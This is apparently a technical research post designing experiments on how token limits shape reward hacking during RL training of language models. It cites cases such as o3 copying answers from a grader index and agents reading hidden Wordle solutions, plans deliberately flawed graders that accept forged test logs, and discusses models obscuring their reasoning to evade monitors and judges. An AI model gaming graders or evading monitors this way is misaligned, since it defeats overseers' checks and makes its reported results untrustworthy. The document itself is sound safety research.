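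A tighter budget can stop an agent from doing a task properly while still leaving it room to cheat. One step in the benchmark asks the agent to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls if done properly. In one run, o3 found an index that the grader used and copied the answers from it in two calls. With a budget of five calls, an agent could still copy the answers but probably couldn't finish the search.

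Something similar happened in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. Reading files didn't count as a turn, so the lower limit restricted honest play without restricting the search for the hidden solution. Across Wordle and two other games, which were made harder in other ways, most models cheated more as difficulty increased. A smaller test budget can therefore increase exploitation, depending on which actions it restricts.

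The same researchers call the repeated cheating in the ten-game Wordle runs "addictive". The agents' weights never changed, but the agents remembered where they had found the solution, so each later exploit needed little or no searching. On a graph, this could look like the onset of an exploit during training, but a new run with an empty memory would start again from the original exploit rate.

Training on ten-game rollouts could make the change permanent. If an agent found the file in game six and used it in the remaining games, GRPO would reinforce the whole rollout, including the search. After enough such updates, the agent might open the file in its first game. A one-game test of agents trained on short and long rollouts would then show the difference, because neither would have time to rediscover the exploit during the test.

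## Run a comparison between limits and judge published ones

A direct test of length limits needs exploits whose length the researcher controls, training runs that differ only in the limit, and enough repeats to distinguish an effect from chance. The design below uses one coding environment, three limits and two ways of handling cut-off rollouts. Its numbers are starting points to check in a small pilot.

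### Plant exploits of known length

The environment is a set of programming puzzles with hidden tests, and the model's reasoning mode is on. The prompt allows the model to attach a log of test results to its program, although honest solutions don't need one. The grader gives full marks if the program passes the hidden tests. Because of a deliberate flaw, it also gives full marks if the log contains enough lines in a fixed wording, such as "case 7 passed", without comparing the log with the program.

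There are three log formats, which need 20, 200 or 800 lines. If each line takes 10 tokens, and the model spends another 300 on brief reasoning and a placeholder program, the exploits have these lengths:

| Lines needed | Exploit length | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 4,000 | Limit of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 tokens | fits | fits | fits |
| 200 | 2,300 tokens | cut off | fits | fits |
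| 800 | 8,300 tokens | cut off | cut off | fits |

The fixed wording prevents the model from shortening a long log to fit the limit, which it could do with most natural exploits. All three exploits also use the same trick, whereas the longer chains of tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* introduced a new kind of step, so length and content changed together.

Each puzzle accepts only one format, named in the prompt. If every puzzle accepted all three, the first exploit to spread could hide the others. Lyu and colleagues found that when one pattern took over a run, it crowded out the rest, so each hacked run revealed only one or two exploits. They also rotated how often each pattern appeared in the fine-tuning data, so that no pattern was always common or always rare. The required lengths should rotate in the same way here, with each format needing 20 lines in one seed, 200 in another and 800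 in a third, in case the model finds one format easier to write.

The starting model has to produce false logs occasionally, or there will be nothing to reinforce. One way to ensure this is to fine-tune the model on its own correct answers, with 3% of them replaced by placeholder programs and false logs. Lyu and colleagues did something similar in six runs, where two planted patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and all six led to hacking.

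With 256 rollouts per step, about 85 are on puzzles that accept a given format. If 3% of those contain the exploit and it fits within the length limit, the grader rewards about 2.6 exploits per step at first. In those six earlier runs, the grader rewarded the winning pattern 378 to 670 times before onset, at 2.1 to 3.4 times the initial rate. Similar figures here would put onset roughly between steps 40 and 130, so 400 steps should be enough. The researcher should write down these predictions before training, as Lyu and colleagues did.

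Planted exploits show how a length limit filters behaviour the model already has, but not whether a longer limit helps a model invent an exploit. A second, smaller set of runs without the planted examples could test that, though few of those runs may produce any hacking.

### Cross the limits with two treatments of cut-off rollouts

Half of the runs at each limit score cut-off rollouts as failures. The other half include them in the group mean but drop them from the update.

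Dropping cut-off rollouts before computing the mean would be a poor choice for the second treatment. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares all three options in GRPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an 8,000-token limit. Dropping cut-off rollouts first raised accuracy among finished responses, but the share of cut-off responses climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell. The report calls this a form of reward hacking. *EasyPPO* found a similar problem with an older algorithm, and this experiment confirms that GRPO has it too. Dropping cut-off rollouts after computing the mean gave results between those of the other two options.

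Scoring cut-off responses as failures can also make accuracy figures misleading. In a related Skywork run that used this scoring, about 40% of responses were cut off at the start of training. Overall accuracy rose during the first 100 steps mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among finished responses dropped sharply. An exploit rate measured only on finished rollouts could also change because more rollouts finish.

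The two treatments should differ most in their effect on exploits after training ends. Under a 4,000-token limit, the 800-line exploit never earns a reward with either treatment. Scoring cut-off attempts as failures penalizes every attempt, so the model should stop trying, while dropping them mostly leaves its tendency to try unchanged. The two models may therefore have the same rate of successful exploits at 4,000 tokens but behave very differently once the limit rises.

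Everything else should stay fixed:

- the puzzles and their order for a given seed
- 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt
- the learning rate, and any constant by which the loss divides
- the prompt, which shouldn't mention the limit

The runs should have no length penalty, and dynamic sampling should be off because it would discard different puzzles under different limits. A few extra runs at each limit with a repaired grader will show how much the limit changes honest performance.

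With six seeds, the main experiment has 36 runs (3 × 2 × 6). Deng and colleagues needed an average of 49 GPU-hours to train Qwen3-4B under a 1,536-token limit. At that rate, 36 runs would take about 1,760 hours, and the runs with a 16,000-token limit would take longer. Their runs on the 0.6-billion-parameter version took about 13 hours each, so the smaller model is a sensible choice for the pilot.

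### Match the runs by updates and by tokens

Matching by updates gives every run the same number of training steps, which tests whether the limit changes what a model learns from a fixed number of attempts. Matching by tokens instead shows which limit leads to more exploits for the same amount of generated text, which is closer to the choice a developer with a budget faces.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose that rollouts average 700, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens under the three limits.

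| Limit | Tokens generated in 400 steps | Steps needed for 410 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 million | 2,286 |
| 4,000 | 205 million | 800 |
| 16,000 | 410 million | 400 |

An unplanted exploit might appear in one rollout in 200,000 and fit under every limit. Each run then has about a 40% chance of sampling it at least once within 400 steps. If the 1,000-token run continues until it has generated 410 million tokens, its chance rises to 95%. A token-matched comparison would then show more hacking under the short limit only because the model had generated nearly six times as many rollouts.

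Comparing models after the same number of updates can underestimate the exploits found under a long limit. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that models may need more training samples to learn to use a larger context window. After 400 steps, a model with a 16,000-token limit may still be learning to use the extra tokens, and may not yet have found exploits that it would find with more training.

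One set of runs can compare the models at both equal steps and equal tokens. The researcher trains the short-limit models until they have generated as many tokens as the runs with the 16,000-token limit, saving checkpoints along the way. This requires a constant learning rate, which Lyu and colleagues used. Deng and colleagues gradually lowered theirs over each run. With that schedule, the model at step 400 of a 2,286-step run would have trained at higher learning rates than a model whose run ended at step 400.

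The number of tokens a run generates also depends on how it turns out. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, runs lasted about 2.7 hours when a pattern took over and shortened the responses, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. A run that hacks early with short answers therefore gets more updates from the same number of tokens, and those extra updates can entrench the exploit. Comparing the number of tokens generated before onset is safer than comparing the exploit rate after all the tokens have been used.

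Raising the number of rollouts per prompt would also equalize the token counts, but Deng and colleagues found that this can make onset earlier. A short-limit run with extra rollouts would mix that effect with the effect of the limit.

### Test every model at the same budgets

After training, every model should take the same test with a budget of 16,000 tokens, which is long enough for all three exploits. Testing again at 1,000 and 4,000 tokens shows which differences depend on the budget.

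Testing models at a single common token budget isn't enough, because their ranking can depend on the budget. Agentica's model card, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, compares a coding model with the model it was trained from. Training used a 16,000-token limit, then a 32,000-token one. With 16,000 tokens to answer, the trained model solved 45.6% of problems and the original solved 50.2%. With 32,000 tokens, the trained model solved 57.9% and the original solved 53.0%. Agentica explains that its model writes longer responses, which a 16,000-token cap often cuts off. A ranking by exploit rate could reverse in the same way, so the results should include the share of responses cut off at each budget.

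### Continue the short-limit models at the long limit

The next stage tests whether a short limit prevents an exploit or only postpones it. The researcher makes two copies of each model trained at 1,000 tokens. One copy continues for another 400 steps at 16,000 tokens and the other continues at 1,000.

Without the second copy, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of a higher limit from the effect of more training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes extending training from 10 to 100 iterations in five simulated environments. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing throughout. New exploits that appear after a change of limit might therefore have appeared without it.

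Where possible, the continuation should also start from a checkpoint saved before the onset of the 20-line exploit. If the model already uses that exploit in most rollouts, it will rarely try anything else, and a longer exploit may never become common. Lyu and colleagues saw new patterns replace old ones later in training, but in those runs the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. Here, the grader accepts every complete log, so a replacement is less likely.

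This stage resembles how some developers already train. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 3,800 GPU-hours. They limited generations to 8,000 tokens until step 1,040, then to 16,000 until step 1,520, and to 24,000 after that. They estimate that reproducing DeepSeek's long training at that model size would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. That estimate covers about 8,000 steps, so shorter rollouts explain only part of the difference.

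The Skywork report has a cleaner comparison, between a run with a 16,000-token limit from the start and a staged run with a limit of 8,000 until step 540 and 16,000 afterwards. In the staged run, response length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit did, and accuracy caught up with the other run's within about 500 steps. Both runs reached about 60% on the AIME 2024 competition, and the staged run saved roughly 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

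So the short first stage did not permanently hold back honest performance, and there is little reason to expect it to do so for exploits either. When the limit rises, exploits that didn't fit before can start to earn rewards. More honest solutions can also finish, which should reduce the advantage of short exploits. Which effect is larger will depend on which exploits the model already attempts. A developer can check this just before each switch by sampling the current model under the next limit and counting the exploits and honest solutions that finish.

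Published staged runs rarely change only the limit. According to *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, a copy of the model's card, the number of rollouts per prompt doubled from 8 to 16 when the limit rose to 16,000. If an exploit had appeared soon afterwards, either change could have caused it. Recipes also treat cut-off rollouts differently. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) raises the limit in stages and counts overlong responses as failures, while DeepCoder's training dropped them from the update. If the argument about attempts is right, a long exploit should return more quickly after a stage that dropped cut-off rollouts.

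### Run enough seeds

Runs with identical settings can start exploiting the reward at very different points in training. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, is the largest record of this variation, with 325 LeetCode runs covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts. All the runs had the same length limit, but they show how much noise a comparison between limits must account for.

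Using five runs to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of 24%, but the error varied widely across the eight combinations of settings tested. It was 9% when the puzzles went from easy to hard, and 45% when the puzzles that had most often led to hacking before training came last. One combination, with a lower learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold of hacking in half of all rollouts. The researchers recorded such runs as reaching it at the last step. Without that combination, the average error is 27%.

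The order of the puzzles can matter as much as a large change in the limit might. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four promising orders, and in real runs onset came 97% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. If two runs differ in both limit and order, the difference in order could easily hide an effect of the limit or be mistaken for one.

For each puzzle, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or any other outcome. It repeatedly samples outcomes and updates these probabilities, using rules learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11%, a smaller error than five real runs gave. The simulator has no input for length, but a researcher could approximate a limit by cutting off the starting model's rollouts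 at that length before estimating the probabilities. This approach would ignore how lengths change during training, and nobody appears to have tested it.

With three runs at each of two limits, even a perfect split doesn't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided exact test. Suppose that all three runs at 16,000 tokens hack and none of the three at 1,000 tokens do. If the limit made no difference, the three hacking runs would be equally likely to be any three of the six. There are 20 ways to choose them, and two of those give a perfect split, one in each direction. The p-value, or the chance of a split at least this extreme, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

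| Runs that hack under one limit | Runs that hack under the other | Two-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.002 |
| 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.06 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.09 |

The last row has the same counts as the LeetCode experiment in which all ten runs hacked on hard puzzles and six of ten hacked on easy ones. Those counts alone are moderately strong evidence. Hacking also started later on the easy puzzles, which strengthens the evidence and is a reason to analyse timing as well as final outcomes.

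With three exploits, three limits and two treatments, some pairs of settings will differ by chance. The researcher should name the two or three most important comparisons before training and correct for multiple comparisons.

### Treat runs that never hack as censored

If a run finishes 400 steps without reaching onset, we know only that onset comes after step 400, if at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Recording its onset as step 400, as Deng and colleagues did, makes the average too early, and leaving the run out makes it earlier still. Suppose three runs reach onset at steps 150, 220 and 310, and two finish all 400 steps without reaching it. Recording those two as 400 gives an average of 296, and leaving them out gives 227. The true average is unknown, but it is above 296.

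The Kaplan–Meier method uses data from every run, including those that end early. At each onset, it multiplies the estimated chance of staying free of hacking by the share of remaining runs that stayed free. Suppose that one of five runs reaches onset at step 150, another crashes at step 200 without hacking, a third reaches onset at step 300, and two finish all 400 steps without hacking. The estimate falls to 4/5 after the first onset. Because of the crash, only three runs remain at the second onset, so the estimate falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The estimated chance of hacking by step 400 is therefore 47%. Counting two hacking runs out of five would give 40%, because it treats the crashed run as one that finished without hacking.

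A log-rank test can then compare the curves for two limits. Using tokens instead of steps in the same calculation gives the token-matched comparison.

Runs that break down need to be counted separately. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 12 of 670 runs degenerated into near-useless output, such as pages of blank lines or programs that made no attempt at the puzzle. Censoring these runs assumes they would otherwise have been as likely to hack as the rest, which may be false, particularly if one limit causes more breakdowns than another.

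### Count what the rollouts did

A rollout counts as an exploit if it receives full marks and its program fails the hidden tests. Incomplete logs, and logs attached to correct programs, go in a separate column for attempts. Neither count depends on what the model writes about its intentions.

Training can change what a model admits. Wong and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which warns that if developers penalize hacks that a monitor finds in a model's written reasoning, the model may keep hacking and obscure its reasoning. Anyone who counted only admissions could mistake this for an improvement.

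A length limit could distort such a count even if training doesn't penalize the reasoning. Suppose that models trained at 1,000 and 16,000 tokens both exploit the grader in 20% of rollouts. The short limit leaves little room for explanation, so the reasoning mentions the exploit in 30% of those rollouts, compared with 80% under the long limit. A search of the reasoning would find rates of 6% and 16%, and the short limit would appear to prevent most of the hacking.

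Asking another language model to judge the rollouts doesn't fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues penalized models during training whenever a judge, Qwen3 235B, flagged a hack. In three of those runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped hacking, and hidden tests are a better check where they exist.

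### Read the pattern of results

The table assumes that the researcher has run every stage.

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The 800-line exploit takes off only at 16,000 tokens, and models trained with less don't use it when tested with 16,000. | The short limits kept training from reinforcing it. |
| It takes off when a short-limit model continues at 16,000 tokens, but not when the copy continues at 1,000. | The short limit postponed the exploit. Raising the limit in stages would let it in. |
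| A new exploit appears in both copies. | Longer training is enough to explain it. |
| After the limit rises, long exploits return sooner in models whose cut-off rollouts were dropped. | Scoring cut-off rollouts as failures had also discouraged attempts. |
| The 20-line exploit takes off sooner at 1,000 tokens, at equal steps. | Fewer honest solutions finish, so the exploit has less competition. The logged advantages should confirm this. |
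| It takes off sooner at 1,000 tokens only when runs are matched by tokens. | The short-limit runs had more attempts and updates. |
| Exploit rates differ when each model is tested at its own training limit, but not at a common budget. | The test budget explains the difference. |
| Exploits are rare and nearly every rollout is cut off. | The model isn't finishing, so the run says little about which exploits it would learn. |
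| Two or three runs per limit show no difference. | The experiment is too small to rule out a large effect. |

If the average rollout length also changes, reweighting the results by length can show how much of a change in the exploit rate comes from the shift in length alone.

Most published experiments will have only one of these stages. Four facts help readers judge them: whether the model could complete the exploit within the limit, how many rewarded examples the run was likely to produce, how many seeds the researchers ran, and whether they measured outcomes directly. The two cases below show how much these facts can matter.

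### A null result at 1,536 tokens

The model never learned to hack within 300 steps in Lyu and colleagues' three control runs, which skipped the fine-tuning on phrases that fool the judge. Someone might conclude that an easily fooled judge is safe to use with a short limit.

These short phrases fit within the limit but were rare. At the rate measured before fine-tuning, a run of 76,800 rollouts would contain about eight, and the judge would reject some of those. In the runs where the model did hack, the winning phrase had been rewarded at least 234 times before onset. At the starting rate, that would take more than 8,000 steps, though fewer if training began to reinforce the phrase.

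Three runs are also too few to show that hacking is unlikely. If each run had a 60% chance of hacking, all three would still avoid it about 6% of the time. All three matching runs with planted phrases hacked, and this three-against-three split has a p-value of 0.10. The explanation has more support than that p-value alone, because across many runs in the wider study, phrases that the model wrote more often and the judge accepted more often took off sooner.

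The null result therefore shows that this starting model rarely wrote the phrases and that 300 steps were not enough to amplify them. A 16,000-token limit wouldn't have made the phrases fit any better. It might have changed the honest success rate or led the model to other ways of fooling the judge, but the experiment provides no evidence on either. A developer with a different starting model should measure how often that model writes the phrases before relying on this result.

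### A mitigation at 512 tokens

Wong and colleagues report reducing reward hacking in their biography task, where the model earns extra reward for detail and learns to invent facts. A language-model judge read each biography, and the training code subtracted reward if the judge flagged it. The first version of this penalty had no effect. After the researchers switched to a more capable judge, lowered its threshold for flagging and replaced some difficult biographies with easier ones, the hacking rate fell by 86 percentage points, back to its level before training.

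The model learned the exploit under the 512-token limit when there was no penalty, so the limit doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers ran ten seeds per setting. They also checked the claims against Wikipedia, so the result doesn't depend on the judge that applied the penalty. When they removed the improvements one at a time, they found that the better judge and the lower threshold were critical.

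The outcome scores also show what the mitigation left undone.

| Training | Detail score | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 23% |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | 0.96 | 11% |
| Flawed reward, improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |
| Reward without the flaw | 0.37 | 49% |

The penalty stopped the model from inventing large amounts of detail, but its biographies were still less accurate than those from a model trained on the repaired reward. Where a developer can fix the reward, that seems better than relying on the judge.

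A longer limit would do little to strengthen this exploit, because the detail score was already close to its maximum and the grader reads only the first paragraph. But it might help the model evade the penalty.

The coding task gives some reason to worry. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against a judge on this task, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Hacks with these features were slightly more likely to fool the judge, though the correlations were very weak. The model had a limit of 1,536 tokens and no reasoning mode. With 16,000 tokens, a model could write much longer justifications, but it is unknown whether they would help it fool the judge.

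The biography result is good evidence that a strong, strict judge can suppress this exploit in short, direct answers. Before using the same penalty with a longer limit, a developer should repeat a few runs at that limit and check the claims independently again. Reasoning should be turned on in these runs if the final model will use it. If the judge flags fewer biographies while the share of unsupported claims stays high, the model has learned to evade the judge.
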